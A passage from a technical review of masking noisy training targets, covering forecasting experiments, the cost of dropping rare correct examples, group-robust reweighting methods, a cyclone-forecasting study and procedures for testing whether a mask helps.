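Late in training, the score can also bring back steps that the mask had dropped as anomalies. Suppose the network improves until its residuals at hours 1, 2 and 4 are all 2 centimetres. Their scores fall to −1, −3 and −1, while the driftwood's score stays at 0 and is now the highest of the five. The anomaly mask would then drop hours 2 and 5 and restore the driftwood. Fu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the network learns the easier steps first and later attempts some that had been masked as anomalies, since a rare storm can return to training this way, but so can faulty readings from a broken sensor.

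### Results on eight datasets

Fu and colleagues tested six forecasting networks on eight datasets. Four of these, known as ETT, record the temperature and load of electricity transformers. The others cover electricity use, exchange rates, weather and flu-like illness. The test data always come from a later period than the training data. Every result is an average over three runs.

The published averages, including the 37.4% for Informer, match the six datasets in the main results table. Adding the other two changes them slightly.

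| Network | Drop in squared error, six datasets | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Crossformer | 15.6% | 15.3% |
| TimesNet | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| iTransformer | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| TimeMixer | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| PatchTST | 3.8% | 3.5% |

The squared error fell in 188 of the 192 combinations of network, dataset and forecast length, and was the same to three decimal places in the other four.

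Most of the largest error reductions were for Informer, a 2021 design that overfits badly. Choosing a better network mattered more than masking. On all eight datasets, PatchTST without a mask had a lower average error than Informer with both masks. For someone who already uses a good network, the relevant error reduction is roughly 4% to 9%.

Fu and colleagues also ran iTransformer with only one mask, and with a random mask that dropped the same share of steps. The table gives mean squared error.

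| Mask | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Electricity | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.273 | 0.164 | 0.235 |
| Random | 0.457 | 0.274 | 0.165 | 0.237 |
| Anomaly only | 0.436 | 0.265 | 0.162 | 0.232 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.431 | 0.266 | 0.159 | 0.234 |
| Both | 0.415 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.229 |

Random masking gave no gain, so the improvement doesn't come simply from training on fewer targets. Each mask helped on its own, and using both worked best. These results don't prove that the masks found bad readings, because a mask could also beat random masking by keeping the network close to a simple model.

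Recomputing the mask during training worked better than fixing it in advance. On ETTh1, one of the hourly electricity transformer datasets, a fixed mask lowered iTransformer's error from 0.458 to 0.426, and a recomputed mask lowered it to 0.415. The fixed mask achieved about three quarters of the recomputed mask's gain on ETTh1, about half on ETTm2, and less than a third on Exchange.

Other losses can provide some of the benefit without dropping any targets. Fu and colleagues compared selective learning with three losses that match the shape, frequencies or local distribution of the whole forecast. Selective learning had the lowest error on all four datasets, but on ETTh1 the best of the other losses reduced the error to 0.427, achieving more than two thirds of selective learning's improvement.

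The comparison omits the most obvious alternative, a robust loss such as absolute error, which removed most of the damage from faulty targets in Cheng and colleagues' traffic experiment. Without that test, it is hard to say how much the added complexity improves forecasts.

### How the masking rates were chosen

The two rates are the method's most important settings, and they vary a great deal between datasets.

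| Dataset | Uncertainty mask | Anomaly mask |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 30% | 30% |
| ETTh2 | 10% | 60% |
| ETTm1 | 20% | 20% |
| ETTm2 | 20% | 50% |
| Electricity | 10% | 10% |
| Exchange | None | 90% |
| Weather | 10% | 20% |
| Flu-like illness | 10% | 10% |

For a new dataset, Fu and colleagues recommend finding the best uncertainty rate first, then the best anomaly rate, and then searching nearby combinations. They suggest starting with 10% for both masks on stable data, 30% for both on noisier data, and 90% for the anomaly mask on highly volatile data. These rates are only defaults, and the best ones may also differ between networks.

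The paper does not report whether the masking rates were chosen on validation or test data. If they were chosen on test data, the results are too optimistic. A search that includes very low rates can nearly always find one that does at least as well as no mask, so the absence of any increase in error across 192 comparisons would then be much less impressive. Tuning could explain part of PatchTST's small gain, but probably not all of Informer's.

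The unmasked networks were also tuned less. Fu and colleagues searched for the best input length but otherwise kept each network's original settings. A fairer test would use the same number of trial runs to tune the unmasked network, for example by adjusting its weight decay or dropout.

### Transfer between transformers

To test generalisation, Fu and colleagues trained three networks on one transformer dataset and tested them on another without further training, using six pairs of datasets. Using both masks lowered all 36 reported errors. The table gives mean squared error without a mask and with both masks, for the pairs with the same time between readings.

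| Trained on → tested on | TimesNet | iTransformer | TimeMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 → ETTh2 | 0.469 → 0.419 | 0.421 → 0.394 | 0.424 → 0.389 |
| ETTh2 → ETTh1 | 0.828 → 0.595 | 0.622 → 0.501 | 0.679 → 0.560 |
| ETTm1 → ETTm2 | 0.321 → 0.288 | 0.276 → 0.271 | 0.275 → 0.267 |
| ETTm2 → ETTm1 | 0.727 → 0.459 | 0.554 → 0.443 | 0.451 → 0.428 |

The results for transfer from ETTh2 to ETTh1 are the most encouraging. Without a mask, TimesNet had an error of 0.499 when trained on ETTh1 itself and 0.828 when transferred from ETTh2, an increase of 0.329. With both masks, the errors were 0.429 and 0.595, an increase of 0.166. The masks therefore lowered the error on familiar data and cut the increase from transfer by about half. They had a similar effect on iTransformer.

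Still, this shift is mild, because the data come from the same type of equipment in two Chinese counties, cover the same two years and contain the same seven variables. The test does not include larger changes, such as a new kind of sensor, a redesigned power grid or a heatwave unlike any in the training data. In the two remaining pairs, the time between readings also changed, from an hour to 15 minutes or the reverse, and the masks reduced the squared error by only 1.6% to 4.3%.

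### Reducing capacity instead of dropping targets

A later method keeps every target and makes noisy windows harder to memorise. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DropoutTS*, vary the rate of dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal values during training. Their program removes the straight-line trend from each input window, splits the rest into waves of different frequencies, and rebuilds the window from the strong ones. The part that it can't rebuild serves as the noise score. After scaling this score to a value ŝ between 0 and 1 within each batch, the program sets the dropout rate to

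p = 0.05 + 0.45 × tanh(kŝ)

where training adjusts the sensitivity k. A clean window gets a rate near 5%, and a noisy one can get up to 50%.

Zhong and colleagues object that making an all-or-nothing choice about each time step loses information and may discard rare events that look like noise. But their own score depends only on the input window, so it treats a faulty target that follows a clean history like any other target.

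They compared the two methods using Informer on the flu data, with 24 weeks of history and forecasts of the next 60 weeks.

| Method | Squared error | Reduction | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.038 | – | 20.0 s |
| DropoutTS | 7.343 | 8.6% | 16.8 s |
| Selective learning | 6.461 | 19.6% | 44.1 s |
| Both | 6.336 | 21.2% | 35.5 s |

Selective learning reduced the error more than twice as much as DropoutTS, but it also took more than twice as long as ordinary training. Training DLinear took 29 of the 44 seconds. That share would shrink for a larger network, and a forecaster can reuse the same DLinear to train several networks if the forecast length stays the same. Fu and colleagues measured only the main network's training time and found that the masks made each epoch about 14% to 20% longer on ETTh1. Storing the residuals also takes memory, about 7 gigabytes for the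 electricity dataset with forecasts of 336 hours.

This comparison covers one network, one small dataset and one forecast length, and the two research teams share two members. Still, it roughly reproduces the original result, a 17.8% reduction that Fu and colleagues found for Informer at the same forecast length but with a different amount of history.

The wider DropoutTS results also help explain Informer's large gains. Across seven datasets, DropoutTS lowered Informer's squared error by 34.2% on average and iTransformer's by 1.1%, without removing any targets. On artificial data with very little noise, it lowered Informer's error by 46.8%. As Zhong and colleagues added more noise, the error of ordinary Informer against the noise-free series eventually fell, apparently because the noise made the series harder to memorise. Informer overfits even when its targets are nearly clean, so a large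 improvement from masking is weak evidence that the mask removed bad targets.

### Extremes and very large models

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may filter out rare extreme events, and that recomputing the masks only reduces this problem. It matters most when the forecast is meant to predict extremes, such as cyclones, and for these cases they recommend further training after deployment. One existing method for this, SOLID, finds past examples that resemble the current input, including ones the masks may have dropped, and uses them to adjust the last part of the network.

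The method also doesn't yet suit forecasting models trained on huge collections of series. These models train on samples drawn from the collection, so they don't produce the repeated forecasts of each time step that the uncertainty mask needs. Estimating a lowest residual for every step isn't practical either. Fu and colleagues suggest using a model that predicts a full probability distribution for each step, and selecting targets based on that distribution. A score computed from the distribution could account for noise in the target itself, which the variance of repeated forecasts leaves out.

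## Rare cases, small groups and extremes that masking throws away

A correct target can look like an error to a network that has seen few similar cases, as the mansion did among the seven house sales. Even an accurate mask drops many such targets, because correct targets usually far outnumber wrong ones.

### How many correct targets a good mask drops

Suppose 10 of 100 targets are wrong, and a mask drops 8 of them along with 9 correct ones. Of the 83 targets that remain, 2 are wrong, so the noise falls from 10% to 2.4%. The mask works well by that measure, but 9 of the 17 targets it dropped, or 53%, were correct.

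Those 9 correct targets are unlikely to be a random sample. If 5 of them come from a group of 10 unusual but correct cases, masking removes half of that group but only 4 of the other 80 correct targets, or 5%.

How much good data a mask discards also depends on how noisy the data were. The table shows the effect of applying the same mask to 1,000 targets. The mask removes 80% of wrong targets and 10% of correct ones.

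| Noise at the start | Wrong targets dropped | Correct targets dropped | Correct share of those dropped | Noise among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 16% | 12.9% |

On fairly clean data, nearly all the targets the mask drops are correct. Whether this matters depends on how much the network could have learned from them.

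### Why rare examples can be worth fitting

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner may have to memorise rare examples, including some useless ones, to get close to the lowest possible error. He models each class, such as birds, as a mixture of subpopulations with a long tail of rare ones. A learner may be unable to classify members of a rare subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.

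In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, fitting its only example improves predictions for about one new case in n. If it is far rarer than that, fitting the example gains almost nothing. A single example cannot show which of these is true, so the learner has to go by the average. Feldman calculates the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

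τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over the possible frequencies. When all the labels are correct, the cost of getting these single examples wrong is at least

expected error − lowest possible error ≥ τ₁ × expected number of single examples misclassified

Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the k-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes. Masking all these examples would raise the error by the same amount, unless the network could predict their labels from other examples.

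Label noise weakens the case for fitting an example. Feldman multiplies the extra error from ignoring a label by κ, the margin by which the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. If the recorded label has a 70% chance of being right and the next most likely label has 20%, the extra error falls by half. When an example has many close neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising a wrong one can do harm. The argument therefore supports masking a "cat" label on one of 500 similar photographs of huskies, but it counts against masking the label on the only photograph of a rare breed, as long as that label is still the most likely one.

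### What removing memorised examples costs

Feldman and Zhang tested this theory by training 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. For each training image, they compared networks trained with it to networks trained without it, and measured the difference in accuracy on every test image. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on one training image.

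They then retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set.

| Test images | Trained on everything | Trained without the influential images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 affected | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Average accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but it fell by 27 points on the 888 affected images, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop.

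A real mask would probably do less damage, because Feldman and Zhang deliberately removed the images that helped the test set most, and some were near-duplicates of test images. The effect was smaller in a broader experiment on ImageNet, where removing the 32% of training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Some of the removed images were mislabelled, which may have offset part of the harm. Masks are safer on data like MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 influential pairs there.

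Later work has mostly supported the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites the language results as support. But the survey warns that memorisation may reduce accuracy when the noise rate is high, and that the theoretical results may not apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. If so, masking one rare target could lower accuracy on inputs that no training example closely resembles.

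### Methods that give high-loss examples more weight

Small-loss selection gives high-loss examples no weight. Methods designed to protect small groups often do the reverse and give them extra weight.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires a group label for every training example, such as "waterbird on land". It minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

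max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ

where n_g is the number of examples in the group and the sum covers only those examples. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report that it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. It needed early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights, because a large network can otherwise fit every training example, which leaves no group with a high training loss.

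Group labels are expensive to collect. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid needing them for the training data:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on all the data, but count each example in the error set several times.

They tested this on four tasks with shortcuts. In CelebA, for example, the task is to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. The last column of the table gives the share of the worst group's training examples that ended up in the error set.

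| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Worst group in error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96.9% |

On Waterbirds, the error set held only about 5% of the training data but almost nine in ten of the waterbirds on land. Masking it instead of giving it more weight would remove most of the evidence that a bird on land can be a waterbird.

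The number of examples a network trains on from each group seems to matter much more than which examples they are. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues replaced each example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Where the groups are known, a simple safeguard is therefore to limit the share of each group that a mask may drop.

### When to mask and when to add weight

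Both approaches start from the same high-loss examples, so the better choice depends on how many of them are mislabeled. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of birds, 500 of which show a bird against a background unusual for its kind. Early in training, the network classifies every photograph by its background, and label errors are equally common among the 500 and the other 9,500.

A photograph then has a high loss if its label contradicts its background. This happens with both mislabeled ordinary photographs and correctly labeled unusual ones.

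| Label noise | Ordinary photographs, wrong label | Unusual photographs, right label | Correct share of high-loss photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 100% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |

Mislabeled examples and examples from the unusual group are equally common when the noise rate equals the group's share of the data, here 5%. Adding weight works better if errors are much rarer than that. If they are much more common, the extra weight goes mostly to wrong labels, and masking will usually improve average accuracy more.

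But the mask still harms the unusual group. At 10% noise, 50 of the 500 unusual photographs have the wrong label, such as a waterbird on land labelled "landbird". These wrong labels match the background, so their loss is low. A mask that dropped every high-loss photograph would remove all 450 correct labels in the group and keep the 50 wrong ones.

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), the first-stage network misclassified true minority examples at every noise level, as intended. But as noise rose, mislabelled majority examples increasingly outnumbered them among the errors, and worst-group accuracy dropped sharply. A robust loss in the first stage did not help, because a network that resists label noise does not predict the wrong labels, so mislabelled examples still count as errors.

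*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras, 2025) studied training data that an attacker had poisoned. In one case, giving extra weight to suspected minority examples raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. In another, a filter meant to remove poisoned examples also removed minority ones, and group robustness fell from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict.

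Some evidence suggests that giving extra weight to high-loss examples can still help when the labels are moderately noisy. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), it worked better than giving extra weight to random examples, even with 10% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted. The paper attributes this to mislabelled examples having erratic losses, while minority examples have consistently high ones. But an ordinary annotation error is the same in every epoch, and its loss can stay high until the network memorises it. CIFAR-10 also has no planted minority group, so the result is weak evidence about cases like Waterbirds.

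### Using a trusted sample instead of the loss

A small set of carefully checked examples can separate high-loss targets that are rare but correct from those that are mislabelled. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) chooses training weights by their effect on the model's performance on such a set. Most correctly labelled minority examples received more weight than majority ones, while mislabelled minority examples received almost none.

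*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, a method that weights training images using a trusted sample instead of the loss. The sample consists of correctly labelled validation images from the small groups. POTER uses features from a pretrained network to compare each training image with the trusted images that have the same label. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" does not resemble real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight, while a correctly labelled waterbird on land gets a lot.

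The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. KNN-RAD is a rival method that corrects labels by looking at similar images.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Group DRO did badly under noise even though it had the group label of every training image. It gives extra weight to a whole group, including the images with wrong labels.

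The contrast was greater when all the errors were in the small groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups wrong, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5%, while POTER's was still 78.3%. KNN-RAD probably did so badly because an unusual image's neighbours were mostly mislabelled too. POTER's main drawback is that it needs a validation set with correct labels and examples from every group that matters. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from that set.

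### DORO, which drops some examples and adds weight to others

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, try to combine masking with extra weight for difficult cases, without group labels in the training data. They start from CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, which trains only on the share α of examples with the highest losses. DORO first removes an even smaller share, ε, from the very top. In each batch, the CVaR version takes these steps:

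1. Sort the examples by loss.
2. Drop the share ε with the highest losses, as likely errors.
3. Train on the share α of the remaining examples with the highest losses.

In a batch of 200 with ε = 1% and α = 10%, the method drops the 2 hardest examples, trains on the next 20 and gives no weight to the 178 easiest.

Zhai and colleagues developed the method after finding that CVaR was unstable on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Training became stable after they removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, taking those with the highest losses 200 at a time. Removing hard but correct examples might also have stabilized it. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels and the instability returned, which is stronger evidence that wrong labels cause it.

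The next table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO helped on all three datasets, though the estimates for CelebA and CivilComments are uncertain by several points. Choosing the best version of each model still required group labels for the validation data, and Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to do without them.

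Worst-group accuracy can be sensitive to the drop rate. On CelebA, with α = 20%, it was highest when the drop rate ε was 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered it. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the dataset, so dropping 1% of the data could remove the whole group if its members had the highest losses.

The theory offers little protection for such a small group. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's expected loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities, three times the DORO loss and

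(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ limits the typical size of the loss and α is now the smallest group's share of the data. With α = 0.8% and ε = 0.5%, this comes to about 27σ, far too large to be a useful guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

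DORO also assumes that errors have higher losses than difficult correct examples. In the bird example, the labels of both kinds conflict equally with the background, so they have the same loss and no pair of thresholds can separate them. DORO is best suited to errors that are rare and extreme, such as a misplaced decimal point.

### Pruning hard examples and filtering easy ones

Adversarial training gives further evidence of what high-loss examples contribute. It teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on inputs with small changes designed to fool it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) dropped part of the training data early in training to save time.

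On CIFAR-10, dropping the examples with the highest losses reduced accuracy on normal images more than it reduced resistance to attack. Resistance was only slightly worse than after dropping examples at random. Dropping the examples with the lowest losses reduced both far more. The easy examples therefore helped most, but the hard ones still improved accuracy on normal images.

They also tried dropping equal numbers from both ends. The table gives results after removing 60% of the data.

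| Dataset and measure | All data | Random 60% dropped | Hardest and easiest dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal images | 79.7% | 64.0% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 44.6% | 33.5% | 25.3% |
| MNIST, normal images | 97.7% | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| MNIST, under attack | 70.1% | 65.5% | 70.1% |

The improvement under attack that Kaufmann and colleagues report on MNIST was only 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of more than 7. The safer interpretation is that MNIST has more training data than a model needs and CIFAR-10 does not, which fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that few MNIST test images depend on a single training example.

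Some filters do the opposite of small-loss selection and remove only easy examples, on the theory that networks solve these with shortcuts. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, tested one called AFLite, which uses simple models to find examples that are easy to predict. They kept only the hardest 10% of the training data for three tasks, including language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

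| Task | Familiar data, before → after filtering | OOD data, before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 89.6% → 62.6% | 61.7% → 65.8% |
| Question answering | 63.8% → 49.6% | 32.9% → 21.4% |
| Digit recognition | 98.4% → 95.3% | 46.0% → 33.7% |

Filtering improved out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy only for language inference, and the whole gain came from the three parts of HANS, a test that targets particular shortcuts. Average accuracy on the other seven OOD tests fell very slightly.

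The smaller training set does not fully explain the drops in performance. For digits, Gokhale and colleagues also trained networks on random samples of the same sizes, and these did better on OOD data than networks trained on filtered data. Removing easy examples can therefore help if they teach a shortcut that fails on the new data, but it can also remove patterns that the network needs for other data.

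### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

The clearest test of losing extremes comes from weather forecasting. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They used weather records from 1979 to 2015 and prepared five training sets:

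- all the data
- no strong tropical cyclones, meaning roughly Categories 3 to 5, anywhere in the world
- no strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- no strong cyclones in the North Atlantic
- random removals that spared every strong cyclone

The random set was a control, the same size as the set with no strong cyclones and about 25% smaller than the full data. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They measured strength by air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. The cutoff for removal was 988 hectopascals (hPa), and Category 5 storms fell below 970 hPa.

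Networks trained on all the data or on the random set forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they underestimated the storms' strength. Networks trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When the forecast began after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast at most a moderate Category 3 storm.

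Standard scores did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms. They failed only on the intensity of strong storms, which warnings of destructive storms depend on.

Networks trained on strong cyclones from elsewhere, but none from the western Pacific, forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in the western Pacific. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The North Atlantic results were also much better than with no strong cyclones at all. Training on powerful storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low, because different physical processes drive them. For a network to forecast a rare event that a mask removes, the training data therefore need other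 events that develop in the same way, not just other extreme values.

The experiment covers one weather model and one kind of extreme, and it removed whole samples. A loss mask would remove only the targets and leave the storms in the inputs, but this might not prevent the failure. If a mask dropped every target in which a cyclone's pressure was below 988 hPa, a strong cyclone would count in training only when it was about to weaken past that threshold, and the network could learn that strong cyclones always weaken. Sun and colleagues did not test such a mask, but Fu and colleagues warn that their own forecasting masks may filter out rare extremes.

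## Testing whether a mask has helped

The weather networks that never trained on strong cyclones scored normally on almost everything else, so a mask can do harm even when the average score is good. A higher average may come from better tuning, stopping training at a better moment, or training on fewer targets, rather than from removing bad ones.

### Five comparisons, in order

Before training anything, check a few hundred training targets by hand to estimate the noise rate, and write down the main measure and the smallest gain worth having. Then compare the masked network with these five:

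| Order | Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All targets, with tuned early stopping | That the mask only made up for training too long |
| 2 | A random mask at the same rate | That dropping any targets would have helped as much |
| 3 | A fixed version of the same mask | That recomputing the mask adds nothing |
| 4 | An oracle mask, after injecting known errors | That wrong targets are the problem at all, if even the oracle gains nothing |
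| 5 | The same mask on clean data, against no mask | That the gain comes from removing errors, if it is just as large here |

The first step is to use early stopping on both the masked and unmasked networks, because it takes little compute and can reverse the result. In the pathology test by Ma and colleagues with half the labels randomly wrong, Co-teaching averaged 82.8% over the last few epochs and plain training averaged 52.3%, but plain training was ahead when both used early stopping. The unmasked network should also get as many tuning runs as the masked one.

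A random mask needs the same rate and the same way of averaging the loss as the mask being tested, since both affect the size of the training steps. Matching the rate within each class is better still, because selection can change the class balance. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) tested methods for choosing training data and found that, on a hate-speech task, one method picked very few hateful examples until it was keeping 90% of the data. Random selection often beat such methods outside the setting they were designed for.

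Some masks clearly beat random masking at the same rate. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) reports 45.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a mask that drops 10% of tokens, and 35.0% for a random mask that drops the same share. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the mask also beat random masking on two other tests. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), however, masking the tokens about which the model was most uncertain barely beat random masking. Masking the easiest tokens helped most, which suggests that the benefit came from reducing overfitting rather than removing errors.

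The fixed mask should start from the same weights as the other networks. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by choosing the tokens first and then restarting from the pretrained model, which removes any influence the dropped targets had on the weights during the scoring run. If the fixed mask does as well as the recomputed one, the fixed mask is the better choice because it is easier to inspect.

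*Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) illustrates the last two comparisons. Freese and Theunissen scored each training image by how far a network's probabilities were from the image's label early in training, then deleted images in order of score and retrained. With 30% of the labels wrong, deleting the highest scores first raised accuracy, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it did about as well as an oracle that deleted the mislabeled images first. Deleting the lowest scores first, the usual order for saving computation, made accuracy collapse because the mislabeled images stayed until the end.

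With clean labels, roughly 40% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of MNIST could be deleted with little loss in performance, and on CIFAR-10 choosing the images by score was only about two points better than choosing them at random. Almost any mask would therefore look harmless on clean MNIST. The clean-data control is informative only on a dataset where removing targets at random hurts performance.

### Choosing the test data

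The test data should include cases like those in training, with checked labels, and at least one dataset that differs from the training data in a way the model will encounter in use, such as images from another hospital or readings from a later year. Rare groups and extreme cases need separate scores.

Ma and colleagues' results show that a method can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on small classes. On a skin-lesion dataset with 20% image-dependent noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two small classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. Overall accuracy also fell, which gave some warning of the problem. But when they removed examples from the pathology data until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than plain training (90.2% against 88.2%) and still did worse on the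 small classes.

### When the test labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines ten widely used test sets for label errors. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The workers confirmed errors in 6% of the ImageNet images. Experts then found faults in 16% of a sample of images that the program had not flagged, which suggests a total closer to 20%. Most of the faulty images in that sample showed more than one class.

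Correcting the errors barely changed the ranking of 34 networks on ImageNet as a whole, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images with a clearly wrong label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, went from 1st to 29th after correction, and the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to 1st. Some of this reversal is unavoidable, since a network that outputs the wrong label cannot also output the right one. But the reversal also means that larger networks had learned more of the annotators' habits and were scoring higher because of them. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if 9% of the test images had such labels, instead of 2.9%.

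A mask that works is at a disadvantage on such a test set. Take 1,000 invented test photographs, 60 of them mislabelled in the same way as the training data:

| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 940 correctly labelled photographs | 846 | 855 |
| Repeats the wrong label on the other 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Gives the true class on the other 60 | 27 | 51 |
| Accuracy on the recorded labels | 87.6% | 86.1% |
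| True accuracy | 87.3% | 90.6% |

The mask raises true accuracy by 3.3 points but appears to lower it by 1.5. Random test errors do less harm because they mostly shrink the measured difference, as they do in a noisy validation set.

Reviewers need to relabel only the test photographs on which the two networks disagree, without knowing which network gave which answer. If both networks give the same answer for a photograph, its label cannot affect the difference between their scores.

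Test series for forecasting have a similar problem. Suppose a river always stands at 200 centimetres, but a faulty sensor records 500 in 1% of hours, in both the training and test data. If both are trained on squared error, a network without a mask predicts 203 and a network with a perfect mask predicts 200. Measured against the recorded test values, the unmasked network has a mean squared error of 891 and the masked network has 900, so the masked network scores worse even though its forecast is correct.

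The test can just as easily make a mask look better than it is. If those high readings were real floods, the mean absolute error would still be 5.9 without the mask and 3.0 with it, even though the masked network would have learned nothing about floods. If someone also cleaned the test series by deleting every reading above 400, the masked network's error would fall to zero. It is safer to remove only faults that a maintenance log or a second gauge confirms, and to score ordinary hours and confirmed floods separately. The flood score should come with a count of false alarms, because a network that always forecasts high water could otherwise score well.

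### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection is a separate test from OOD generalisation. It measures how well a network can identify inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a skin lesion classifier. The usual metric is again the AUC, which here is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a familiar one.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors of unfamiliar images on 396 image classifiers. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUC fell by more than 0.05. Most detectors could not tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones the classifier had misclassified. For the simplest detector, which uses the probability of the predicted class, the median AUC on that task was about 0.5, or chance, however accurate the classifier was. The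 study used only ordinary training and left methods designed for noisy labels to later work.

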